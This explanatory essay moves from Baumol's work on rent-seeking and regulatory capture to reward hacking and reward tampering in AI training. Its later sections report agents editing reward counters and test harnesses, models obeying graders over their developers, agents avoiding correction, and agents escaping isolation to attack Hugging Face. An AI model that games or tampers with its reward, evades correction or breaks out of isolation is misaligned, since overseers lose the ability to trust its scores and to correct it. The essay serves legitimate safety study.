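A simple model, which is only an illustration and not Baumol's own, shows how strongly payoffs could matter. Someone has one unit of effort. They put a share e into production, which earns them A√e, and the rest into winning favours from the state, which earns them B√(1−e). The square roots mean that each extra hour spent on an activity earns less than the one before. The person chooses e to make

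A√e + B√(1−e)

as large as possible. At the best split, a little more effort would earn the same in either activity, so A/(2√e) = B/(2√(1−e)), which gives

e/(1−e) = A²/B²

With A fixed at 100, the results are as follows.

| B | Share of effort in production | Output | Rents collected | Person's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 89.4 | 22.4 | 111.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 200 | 20% | 44.7 | 178.9 | 223.6 |

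When B doubles from 100 to 200, the share of effort in production falls from a half to a fifth. Output falls by about 37 per cent, although the person is as talented as before and earns 58 per cent more, at other people's expense. A government could recover the lost output by returning B to 100. It could also try to find 58 per cent more entrepreneurs, but total rents would then rise by 58 per cent too.

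The exact numbers depend on the square roots, and a different curve would make the shift larger or smaller. Few people divide their own time between production and lobbying. Baumol expects that when payoffs change, some people who are good at the old activity will drop out and others who are good at the new one will replace them. Society's effort still moves in the same direction. The arithmetic would apply to any optimizer that splits its effort this way, though only experiments can show whether AI systems in training do.

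### Rome, China and the water mill

Baumol's evidence is historical. He takes ancient Rome as a case in which people had skill and wanted wealth, but lost too much prestige by using their skill to get rich. Upper-class Romans had no qualms about making money from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero, who had a reputation for honesty, governed the province of Cilicia for a short term and came home with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits, more than three times what he once described as a luxurious annual income. Trade and industry could also make people rich, but they carried a stigma, and Romans left much of this work to former slaves. Engineers in Alexandria built a working steam engine, but it was used only to open and close temple doors. Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but it did not come into general use until the fifth or sixth century AD.

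In imperial China, the best route to wealth and standing was an examination in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. During the Song dynasty the state held it every three years, and only a few hundred people passed each time. Successful candidates often went into debt to get a post and recovered the money from the people they governed. The emperor could confiscate a rich merchant's property, so merchants put their profits into land or into educating their sons for the examination. China had paper, gunpowder and elaborate water clocks, yet some historians find that industry did not grow much as a result.

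In early medieval Europe, by contrast, the most ambitious men were highly innovative. Barons got rich by seizing each other's land and castles, and warriors and builders developed better armour and crossbows, cavalry tactics that relied on the stirrup, and stone castles whose round towers had no corners for attackers to dig under. Baumol uses this period to show that a society can have plenty of enterprise and invention and gain little from either.

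From about the eleventh century, towns won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the church and the kings made private war harder. The Cistercians, an order of monks, were exempt from tolls and the church tithe, which let them keep more of what they earned, and they built and improved water mills on a large scale. By the early fourteenth century there were 68 mills on less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Baumol's best comparison is with the Romans, who knew about water mills but hardly used them. In the fourteenth century the Hundred Years' War made fighting more profitable again, and the boom ended.

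The monks also fit awkwardly into Baumol's categories, because they used their mill for both production and rent-seeking. After building it, they went to court to stop their neighbours from grinding grain with animals, and Baumol suspects that the monopoly may have attracted mill builders more than the efficiency did.

Baumol doesn't claim to have proved anything. He relied on historians' work, acknowledges that scholars dispute much of it, and notes that other things changed at the same time, such as the arrival of the plague in the fourteenth century. Some historians think the Romans ignored the water mill because they had slaves. Baumol replies that slaves cost money to feed, so a landowner who wanted to get richer would still have saved by using water power. He also chose famous episodes whose outcomes he already knew, a weakness he doesn't discuss at length.

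He has better examples of how quickly rules can change what pays. Parliament restricted royal grants of monopoly in 1624, which may have pushed people who had lived off such grants towards farming and industry. Even if nobody changed occupation, more failures among the monopoly seekers would have shifted the balance the same way. Japanese firms rarely sued each other. To bring an antitrust suit, they first needed permission from a government commission, which seldom gave it, whereas American firms could sue freely and collect triple damages. Many observers nevertheless attributed the lack of lawsuits in Japan to national character.

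Boettke and Piano (2016), in *Baumol's productive and unproductive entrepreneurship after 25 years*, regret that few economists copied Baumol's method of comparing cases. They apply it to Russia in the 1990s, where the government announced free markets and sold state property, but people could not trust the new rules to last. Talented people who might have built companies went into black markets and organized crime instead.

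### Engineers and lawyers

In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argued that very able people choose the occupation in which their ability earns them the most, which depends on the size of the market and how much of what they create they can keep. The economy grows when they start companies and innovate, whereas rent-seeking only redistributes wealth. The economists couldn't observe these choices directly for whole countries, so they used what students studied as a proxy. Countries grew faster where a larger share of students studied engineering and more slowly where a larger share studied law.

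This fits Baumol's hypothesis, but there are other possible explanations. A country whose factories are expanding will attract students to engineering, so growth may cause the enrolment. Lawyers help clients collect rents, but they also help strangers trade with each other by writing contracts and settling disputes. *Institutions and allocation of talent* (2017) defends using fields of study because choosing one is among the largest investments most people make, presumably with future earnings in mind. It treats only "excessive" enrolment in law as a sign of rent-seeking, which is reasonable, but nobody knows how many lawyers a country needs.

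### Why rent-seeking can feed on itself

In the effort-splitting model, A and B are fixed. In Krueger's model of import licences, the total rent was fixed, so each new licence seeker made licence seeking less rewarding, and the number of seekers settled at a single level. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* that more rent-seeking may instead make production even less attractive, leading more people to give up producing.

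A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. A farmer can grow a crop for sale worth 100, or food for the family worth 40, which nobody can take. Anyone can stop farming and live off the farmers who sell crops, taking up to 60. No farmer will lose more than 60, because growing food for the family would then leave them with more.

| Rent-seekers per 10 farmers | Each farmer keeps | Each rent-seeker gets |
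|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 70 | 60 |
| 8 | 52 | 60 |
| 15 | 40 | 40 |

If there are fewer than about 7 rent-seekers for every 10 farmers, farming pays better, and rent-seekers go back to farming until none are left. Above that ratio, rent-seeking pays better, and farmers switch to it until there are 15 rent-seekers for every 10 farmers and everyone earns 40. Either outcome lasts once a society reaches it.

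Small reforms don't help a society in the bad state. Suppose better policing lowers the limit on what each rent-seeker can take, from 60 to 50. With 15 rent-seekers for every 10 farmers, each rent-seeker was already getting only 40, so nothing changes. The limit has to fall below 40 before anyone has a reason to return to farming.

Murphy and colleagues give several reasons rent-seeking might become more attractive as it spreads. Once a country has a body of law to sue under, each further lawsuit is cheap. When one company hires lobbyists, its rivals may need their own to defend themselves. And an official who takes bribes runs less risk of punishment if most of the others do too. They also think rent-seeking by officials does particular harm to new businesses, which need permits and licences more than established ones and have fewer friends in government and less cash for bribes. If so,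 this kind of rent-seeking would slow growth as well as lower income.

Acemoglu (1995), in *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, builds the same idea into a model of investment. Let p be the share of people who are rent-seekers, and q the share of output that an entrepreneur keeps after meeting one. On average the entrepreneur keeps 1 − p + pq of what they produce. If 30 per cent of people are rent-seekers and each takes half of an entrepreneur's output, the entrepreneur keeps 85 per cent on average, and so invests less than they otherwise would. People are content with their occupations when

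(1 − p + pq)(a + x) − c(x) = (1 − p)R

The left side is the entrepreneur's return, where a is basic output, x is the extra output from investment and c(x) is its cost. The right side is the rent-seeker's return, which is the bribe R multiplied by the chance of meeting an entrepreneur to demand it from. Both sides fall as p rises. If the left side falls faster over some range, the economy can have one equilibrium with no rent-seekers and others with many, and everyone is worse off in the equilibria with more rent-seekers.

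This makes Baumol's advice harder to follow. He recommends changing the payoffs, but in Acemoglu's model the payoffs depend partly on what people are already doing. Careers also last for decades, so young people choose their work in an economy full of rent-seekers who made their choice long ago. Baumol knew he had left out how a society comes to want better rules, and he thought economists had little to contribute to that question. But people who profit from the existing rules have a reason to defend them, as the truckers did.

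### Testing the idea across American states

Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, compared the 48 mainland states, which share a currency and a federal government but have different state laws and taxes. He measured the quality of their rules with an index of "economic freedom" that runs from 0 to 10. He estimated how several kinds of activity varied with the index, controlling for age, education, population density and the proportion of men.

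| Measure | Average state | Difference where the index is one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested per resident | $82 | +$32 |
| Patents per 100,000 residents | 22.3 | +8.2 |
| Political organizations in the state capital per million residents | 2.6 | −1.7 |
| Score for abuse of the courts (0 to 100) | 57.3 | −6.2 |

States with a higher index had more of the activities that Sobel counts as productive and fewer of those he counts as unproductive. He also combined all his measures into a single score for each state, which accounts for about a third of the differences in median household income.

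The differences between the states ranked 15th and 35th would be about half as large as those in the table. The table shows the effects of a one-point difference in score, which he describes as roughly the gap between those states, but the scores he lists for them are 7.0 and 6.5.

The evidence on lobbying is the weakest. When Sobel compared only the rankings of states, he found no detectable relationship between the index and any of his three counts of lobbying organizations. A weak one appeared after he removed five states, including New York and Washington. The counts are also crude. They cover only organizations in the state capital, so New York may appear to have almost no lobbying because many of its interest groups have offices in New York City instead of Albany. Every state has at least a few of these organizations, so dividing by population gives states with few people, such as North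 Dakota and Montana, some of the highest counts per person. The counts also don't distinguish groups that want a subsidy from groups that want to stop one.

The score for abuse of the courts comes from a survey of lawyers by groups that include the US Chamber of Commerce, whose member businesses have an interest in the answer. The index of economic freedom has a similar problem. It gives higher marks for smaller government, lower taxes and lighter regulation of labour, but a state could have all three and still give tax breaks to whichever company lobbied hardest. Sobel recommends cutting state income taxes, but he notes that Wyoming, which has none, ranks 37th on his combined score.

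Later research has not cleanly tested Baumol's hypothesis. In their 2023 review, Minniti and colleagues report mixed evidence linking entrepreneurship to growth, and mixed results from government programmes that train entrepreneurs or lend them money. Baumol's hypothesis would explain some of this, because a count of new businesses includes those that live off subsidies. But many new businesses do little for growth simply because they stay small, which is unrelated to rent-seeking. Minniti and colleagues also suggest that policies to support entrepreneurs have made those entrepreneurs less productive. Sobel had worried about this, since subsidies give enterprising people a reason to become good at applying for them.

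### When breaking or changing a rule does good

All these tests treat time spent on the rules as lost to production. Douhan and Henrekson (2008), in *Entrepreneurship and Second-best Institutions*, object that this makes sense only where the rules are already close to the best possible. Where the rules are bad, someone who gets around them or gets them changed may leave society better off, like the smuggler in the monopoly example who supplied people the monopolist had priced out. Douhan and Henrekson distinguish business entrepreneurship, which takes place within the rules, from institutional entrepreneurship, which alters how the rules work. Either kind can be good or bad for society.

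The effort-splitting model can accommodate this. Suppose the person with A and B both at 100 spends half their effort on the state. Their output falls from 100 to 70.7, so society gives up about 29. If the effort only wins a favour, that 29 is a loss. But if it removes a pointless permit and so raises the output of a hundred other people by 1 each, society is about 71 better off, even if the person acted entirely for their own profit.

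Minniti and colleagues give examples from China, where entrepreneurs lobbied for the freedom to do business that the state banned or tightly controlled, and sometimes broke the law to show that this freedom worked. The authorities responded with market reforms in farming, finance and industry, which also benefited other businesses. Many other entrepreneurs work around a rule without changing it, which economists call evasive entrepreneurship. The rule's actual effects seem a better guide to how evasion affects society than the intentions behind the rule, since a well-meant rule can do harm and a rule that an industry wanted for selfish reasons can still protect people. Minniti and colleagues cite a view that the effect depends on the intentions.

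This objection weakens Baumol's categories more than his main claim. Payoffs could still decide where effort goes even if some of the effort spent on rules is useful. But the objection means that counts of lobbyists or lawyers can't measure waste, because they include campaigns to open markets as well as campaigns to close them. Profit doesn't separate useful efforts from wasteful ones either, since a builder may save as much money by avoiding a pointless permit as by avoiding a fire inspection.

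## Can rules be bent to suit an industry without anyone intending it?

People who worry about AI sometimes cite markets as an example of something that has no mind but can still be dangerous. When privileges are more profitable than production, effort shifts from producing things to influencing the rules. If this can happen without anyone wanting it, an AI system might also weaken its own oversight without wanting to.

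This argument combines two mechanisms, planning and selection. In planning, a lobbyist foresees what a law would do and works to get it passed. Selection requires no foresight, because firms that happen to enjoy favourable rules survive and grow, and rules that happen to have determined defenders stay in force.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the case for selection. A firm can't know what an action will earn, only the range of possible results. If one plan has a higher average return and another carries less risk, "maximize profit" doesn't tell the firm which to choose. Alchian therefore asked which firms survive, and concluded that they are the ones that make some profit, whatever their reasoning or luck.

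Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will end up, although no traveller chose wisely. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. The leaves on a tree grow roughly where they would if each one were seeking sunlight, because leaves in the sun grow better. In the same way, a firm whose habits happen to be profitable gains the resources to expand.

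A rule can come to suit an industry without anyone intending it, because it affects which firms survive. Suppose a legislature wants fewer injuries and requires a machine that only large factories can afford. Nobody lobbied for the requirement, but small factories close and large ones grow. Twenty years later every surviving firm suits the rule, and the rule keeps newcomers out, so it looks as if the industry had asked for it.

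Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that American safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in southern states, and called this predation. They argued that the effects were not unintended by-products, citing uneven enforcement and Congress's lack of interest in reform. Carpenter and Moss think this infers far too much from statistical associations. An industry may also benefit from a rule through coincidence, mistakes or an agency's gradual drift. Uneven enforcement is some evidence of intent, but Congress's lack of interest is weaker evidence, because the firms with most reason to complain may have closed.

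Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so a rule that suited an industry by accident would not count. Under a definition that doesn't require intent, capture can happen without anyone planning it. The state bank examiners who seem to have been protecting weak local economies may be an example, and cultural capture may be another.

Long survival is also poor evidence of planning. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance. The East India Company kept part of its monopoly for more than two centuries, but historians know it planned this from the record of its loans and bribes, not from how long the monopoly lasted.

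### Does selection favour firms that lobby?

Alchian points out that how common a behaviour becomes depends on how often people try it and how likely it is to survive. Selection alone explains only survival. A shop can charge a better price by accident, but someone has to write a tariff schedule, even if they don't mean it to suit the industry.

Selection can also work against lobbying. Suppose the tariff from the first example benefits ten equal firms instead of one. The campaign still costs 1 million and raises total profits by 3 million, so each firm gains 300,000. The firm that paid for the campaign is 700,000 worse off, while its nine rivals are better off. If only selection were at work, the lobbying firm would be the most likely to disappear. Selection favours lobbying when the firm that pays also collects most of the benefit, as with an exclusive licence.

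Lobbying might still spread by imitation. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms had in common, whether or not it caused their success. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how firms would preserve and copy profitable behaviour that nobody had consciously chosen. Winter also argued that selection is weak where competition is weak. A privilege protects its holder from competition, so a protected firm can survive many mistakes, including wasteful lobbying.

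The pressure on firms to take part also seems modest, since many of the largest American companies had no political action committee, though some may have lobbied in other ways.

### Rules that outlast their authors

Selection is more convincing as an explanation of which rules last. Suppose that each year a legislature passes ten rules that happen to favour some industry and ten that happen to burden one. Industries defend the favourable rules, so the legislature repeals only 2 per cent of them a year. They also press for the repeal of the others, whose beneficiaries are too scattered to resist, and 20 per cent of those disappear each year. If R is the number of new rules a year and δ the share repealed, the number in force after n years is

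R × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)/δ

| Years | Favourable rules in force | Burdensome rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 91 | 45 |
| 50 | 318 | 50 |
| Eventually | 500 | 50 |

In this example, the legislature never favours industry when it passes rules, but favourable rules eventually outnumber burdensome ones ten to one. The imbalance comes entirely from the repeal rates, which are invented.

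Mancur Olson made a related argument about lobbies in his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists among its implications that societies accumulate more organizations for collective action the longer they remain stable. These groups also decide slowly and fix prices more often than quantities. In an example from Econlib, steel producers win limits on imports, and other industries see this and form their own lobbies. Each lobby pursues its own aims, but together they slow growth, which none of them wants.

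Olson predicted that countries where dictatorship or occupation had destroyed special-interest groups would grow quickly once they had a stable legal order, and he pointed to Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Both did grow quickly, but they were also rebuilding with skilled workforces, which would probably have produced rapid growth for a while anyway.

People can even go on defending a rule after it has stopped making them richer. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) argued that the gains from a privilege go to whoever holds it when it begins. Later holders pay for those gains in the price of entry, so they earn only normal returns.

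A taxi driver who would work for 20 an hour but earns 35 because the city limits licences shows how this happens. Over 2,000 hours a year, the limit is worth 30,000 to the driver. If the driver can sell the licence and investors expect a 10 per cent return, it will sell for about 300,000. The buyer then gives up the 30,000 a year that the money could have earned elsewhere, which leaves 20 an hour for the driving. Yet if the city removes the limit, the buyer loses the 300,000. Carden and Moore (2025), in *The transitional gains trap*, use Tullock's idea to explain why inefficient institutions persist.

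These drivers didn't design the rule and don't profit from it in the ordinary sense. They only want to keep what they paid for. That desire takes very little planning, but without it the rule would be much easier to repeal.

### If one lobbyist refuses

Every tariff campaign has involved people who wanted a tariff, or at least wanted to be paid for obtaining one. A skeptic of the comparison with AI can therefore argue that the history of lobbying is evidence about how minds respond to incentives, and that we can learn little from it about a system that may have no goals.

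The usual reply is that the outcome doesn't depend on any one person's wishes. If a lobbyist turns down the work on principle, the manufacturer hires another, and if a manager objects, the owners can replace them.

How well this works depends on how many people could do the job. If 100 lobbyists could run a campaign and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. If only three people have the necessary connections, the chance is about 14 per cent. Refusals can also raise the price of a campaign.

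Even when the reply works, it shows only that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular person wanting it. However many lobbyists there are, one of them still has to accept the job, and every replacement can plan. The owners must also want the profit enough to keep looking for someone willing.

The reply does refute the idea that harm requires people who want it. The manufacturer wanted extra profit and had no interest in making its buyers poorer. The factory owners in Krueger's study didn't want idle machines, only the import licences that came with them. But in both cases, people were still acting on their desires.

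Some rules are shaped deliberately. Eli Lilly lobbied for a particular tax provision, and American truckers lobbied to keep controls on entry and prices. Selection may help explain why such rules last or why firms that benefit from them grow, but it doesn't explain how a specific clause got into a bill.

### Can a firm itself have goals?

Some philosophers would attribute intentions to the firm as well as to its staff. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), which builds on a 2011 book by List and Philip Pettit, defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A firm can meet these conditions through its forecasts, targets and decisions. List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, which gives us a provisional reason to believe that they are.

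A group's decision can also conflict with what most of its members think about the reasons for it. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses three judges deciding whether to order a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, but if they vote on each fault separately, both votes fail 2 to 1 and there is no retrial.

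A company's board could get the same result. Suppose its three directors have agreed to campaign for an import ban if foreign products are unsafe or if foreign governments subsidize them unfairly. One director believes only the safety claim, another only the subsidy claim, and the third neither. The board votes two to one for the campaign, although two of the three directors reject each reason for it.

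Critics of group agency reply that members can vote strategically to get the result they care about, in which case the group's position reflects theirs. Either way, the firm or its directors plan the campaign.

List doesn't think every group is an agent. Workers on strike act together, but he counts only the individual workers as agents. By the same reasoning, an industry of separate firms is not an agent unless it has something like a trade association that decides and acts for it.

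List also describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, under which something is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. We can predict where Friedman's leaves grow from the effect of sunlight just as well as by treating them as agents, so we don't need to give them goals. Selection can similarly explain why an industry's surviving factories are large, but it can't easily explain why Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount if the FAA required simulator training. The promise makes sense only if someone was thinking about a decision the regulator had not yet made.

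### Training as selection

AI training is also a selection process, since it strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well. If a system stumbles on a way to raise its own score, and the training algorithm uses the altered score, training will make that behaviour more common, whether or not the system has any notion of a score. So evidence that a system doesn't want to tamper with its reward isn't enough to show that it won't learn to.

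If the system never tries to change its own score during training, however, training can't strengthen that behaviour. The system might still carry over a related habit, such as editing files it was supposed to leave alone, into a situation where a file contains its score. A system that plans could also foresee what changing the score would achieve and do so at the first opportunity, without practice.

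List regards some AI systems, such as driverless cars, as agents in his modest sense, but a system can have goals without having any about its own reward. We can't learn from the history of lobbying whether trained models aim at reward, because lobbyists are people and we already know that people plan. Developers who are unsure need precautions against both possibilities. Removing opportunities to tamper during training deals mainly with selection. A system that might plan also needs safeguards after training, when it may have new opportunities.

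## What is reward tampering, and how does it differ from exploiting a flaw?

Suppose an AI agent that drives a delivery van earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. It can deliver at most 10 a day, and a program in the van counts them. On a slow day, the agent could split one order into several small parcels, and the counter would record them correctly. It could also edit the counter to read 100. Splitting the order is reward hacking, which leaves the scoring process unchanged, while editing the counter is reward tampering.

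### Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone makes it the target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) illustrates the law with a story, probably invented, about a nail factory. When its quota was for the number of nails, the factory made an enormous number of tiny, useless ones, and when the quota was changed to weight, it made huge ones that were just as useless. The factory exploited flaws in the quotas without falsifying any figures, whereas a manager who bribed the official weighing the nails would have been tampering.

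A measure can work well for a while before it fails. While the delivery agent is learning the roads, a higher count means more orders reach customers. Once shorter routes become hard to find, splitting orders is the easier way to reach a count of 10, and the count keeps rising while customers get nothing more. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the risk grows with ability, since a more capable system is better at finding differences between the measure and what its designers wanted.

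### What the agent alters

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides tampering into two main types. The agent can interfere with the reward function or with the information the reward function receives. The first type includes interfering with the human feedback that trains or corrects the reward function, because this also changes the function.

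| Behaviour | What the agent alters | Delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Nothing in the scoring process | Splits one order into several parcels |
| Tampering with the reward function | The program that computes the score | Edits the counter to read 100 |
| Tampering with feedback | The human judgements that train or correct the program | Avoids a manager who is coming to fix a faulty counter |
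| Tampering with inputs | The information the program receives | Makes the van appear to be at an address it never visited |

Tampering with inputs is the closest of these to reward hacking, because the program still works as its designers wrote it. Everitt and colleagues describe it as one way of gaming a reward function. But when an agent tampers with inputs, the information the program receives no longer reflects the facts. When the agent splits an order, the program receives accurate information but rewards the wrong thing.

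These definitions also depend on the designers' assumptions. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, but nobody would call that tampering. The designers have to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function, and how far the agent may influence it or its inputs. Otherwise, there is no basis for distinguishing an edited counter from any other change in the world.

Everitt and colleagues draw each situation as a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow runs from each thing to whatever it can affect. The agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

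The designers of the delivery agent want its decisions to affect its reward through the parcels it delivers. Reward hacking uses this same path but produces deliveries that nobody wanted. In tampering, the agent affects its reward in ways the designers didn't intend, by altering the counter itself or the van's location sensor, which affects what the counter receives.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an agent that already gets the highest reward whatever it does gains nothing by editing its counter. But there is no incentive without a path, so a designer can rule out a kind of tampering by removing an arrow.

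### Judging the future by today's rule

One way to remove an arrow is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization, and trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who faced the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. A standard agent chooses the plan with the largest total of

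R(S_t; Θ_t)

over future times t. Here S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function that will be in force then. The alternative is to maximize the total of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

where Θ_k is the reward function in force at time k, when the agent makes its decision. The agent still predicts the future, but it scores every prediction with today's rule.

Suppose the delivery agent plans five days ahead. Editing the counter would take the whole first day, and the counter would read 100 from that evening on.

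| Plan | Parcels delivered | Total of future readings | Value under today's reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every day | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Edit the counter, then deliver | 40 | 500 | 40 |
| Edit the counter, then stop work | 0 | 500 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes future readings makes the edit, and afterwards has no reason to deliver anything. An agent that uses today's reward function can predict equally well that the counter would read 100, but today's function gives 1 per parcel. The edit delivers no parcels, so it is worth zero, and the agent loses the 10 it would have earned from deliveries that day. The diagram for this agent has no arrow from the future counter to the reward.

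### What this design leaves unsolved

An agent that doesn't want to change its reward function may also want to stop others from changing it. Suppose the company decides that letters matter more than parcels, and a manager will come on the first evening to change the reward to 1 per letter. The agent could avoid the manager by taking a detour, but it would deliver 2 fewer parcels. If it accepts the change, it will spend the other four days delivering letters, which are worth nothing under its current function. Under that function, accepting the change is worth 10 and avoiding the manager is worth 48, so the agent takes the detour.

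Everitt and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, adapted from work on making agents safe to interrupt. The agent plans as if it will keep following today's function, even if the function changes later. It then expects 50 if it keeps working and 48 if it takes the detour, so it doesn't avoid the manager. Once the manager has changed the function, the agent delivers letters.

In their example, an agent in a simple grid should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent meets a user who corrects it. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that foresees how a new function would change its behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores this effect gets corrected and collects diamonds. But this last agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents,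 so designers have to decide whether correction or protection matters more.

The design also doesn't prevent tampering with inputs. The delivery agent valued the edit at zero because its reward function scored parcels. If the function scored the number on the counter's display instead, the current function would value a display of 100 at 100, even if the agent had tampered with the display. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bill Hibbard to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has faked its location still knows that it didn't visit the address. The proposal works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard when those beliefs are the internal state of a neural network.

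Reward hacking also remains, because splitting an order earns extra under the current reward function. The guarantees also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If customers could inspect the function and gave more work to agents whose functions they liked, the agent could gain by changing its own. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these principles still need to be turned into practical training methods and tested.

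### Would a trained system want reward?

The mathematics of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, describes agents that maximize reward. In practice, the reward is a number in a computer that the agent might be able to access. Bengio and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable reward-maximizing agent would tamper with it. They compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it is fully grown. Since people would try to stop the tampering, the agent would also have reasons to hide its plans and avoid being shut down, even if it had never tampered during training.

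Turner (2022) objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems won't come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". Rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens whatever computation led it to recognize, approach and pick up the litter. The reward "chisels" habits of thought into the system, which may never form a goal about the reward itself. A delivery agent that never edited its counter in training may have learned only to deliver parcels.

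Critics reply that a more capable system may well learn a goal very close to reward, because that goal fits everything that happened in training. Some training methods also teach a system to estimate its future reward explicitly and choose actions by that estimate. But Turner's argument does show that nobody can infer that a system wants reward just from the fact that reward shaped it, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system pursues reward.

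In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

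| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader in both cases, against what it believed the leadership wanted. This is good evidence that training can make behaviour depend on beliefs about reward. But these versions had received no safety training, and the experiment measured obedience to a grader, not tampering with one. A model might also follow the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, so Turner could still be right that reward is not what it ultimately values. Even so, a system that wants reward only as a means could tamper to get it.

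### Tampering in experiments

Denison and colleagues carried out the best-known early experiment on tampering in 2024. They trained language models on a series of tasks whose scores became easier to game, then gave them tasks they had not seen before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models sometimes rewrote their own reward function, in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, although nobody had trained them to do so. Retraining the models not to game their scores did not eliminate the behaviour, nor did training them to be harmless.

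The result shows that a habit of exploiting flaws can lead to tampering without any practice at tampering. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the series of tasks to encourage gaming, and the models are now old. Even a rate below 1 per cent could matter during training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They rate the evidence for reward hacking, which they define to include tampering, as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of reward hacking. It rests on two studies, and only the one by Denison and colleagues concerns tampering. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The reviewers also note that they favoured influential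 studies, which probably overrepresents striking results.

Some newer AI agents have more opportunities to tamper because they improve themselves by repeatedly editing their harness, the software that runs a language model, gives it tools, tests it and records the results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model search the published records of four such systems and one automated research system for edits that made results look better than they were or broke other rules of sound testing and record-keeping.

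| System | Rounds with at least one suspect edit | Average suspect edits per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne (research system) | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These figures include more than reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. Wang and colleagues also count edits that lose the record of where a result came from or leave out a required step, whether or not the edit helped the agent, so an ordinary programming mistake could be counted.

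The auditor also makes errors. In tests with planted edits, it found 74.9 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If each clean round contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would wrongly flag about 48 per cent of those rounds. The true figure is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues made the harmless edits resemble the bad ones. Still, the percentages are better evidence that the problem is common than of how common it is.

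It is more worrying that suspect edits persist. The best agent at the end carried an average of 5.2 suspect edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some appeared in the first ten rounds and lasted for 80 to 100 rounds. A system that selects agents by their scores is unlikely to remove an edit that raises the score.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about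 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked in order to understand how the test's scorer worked.

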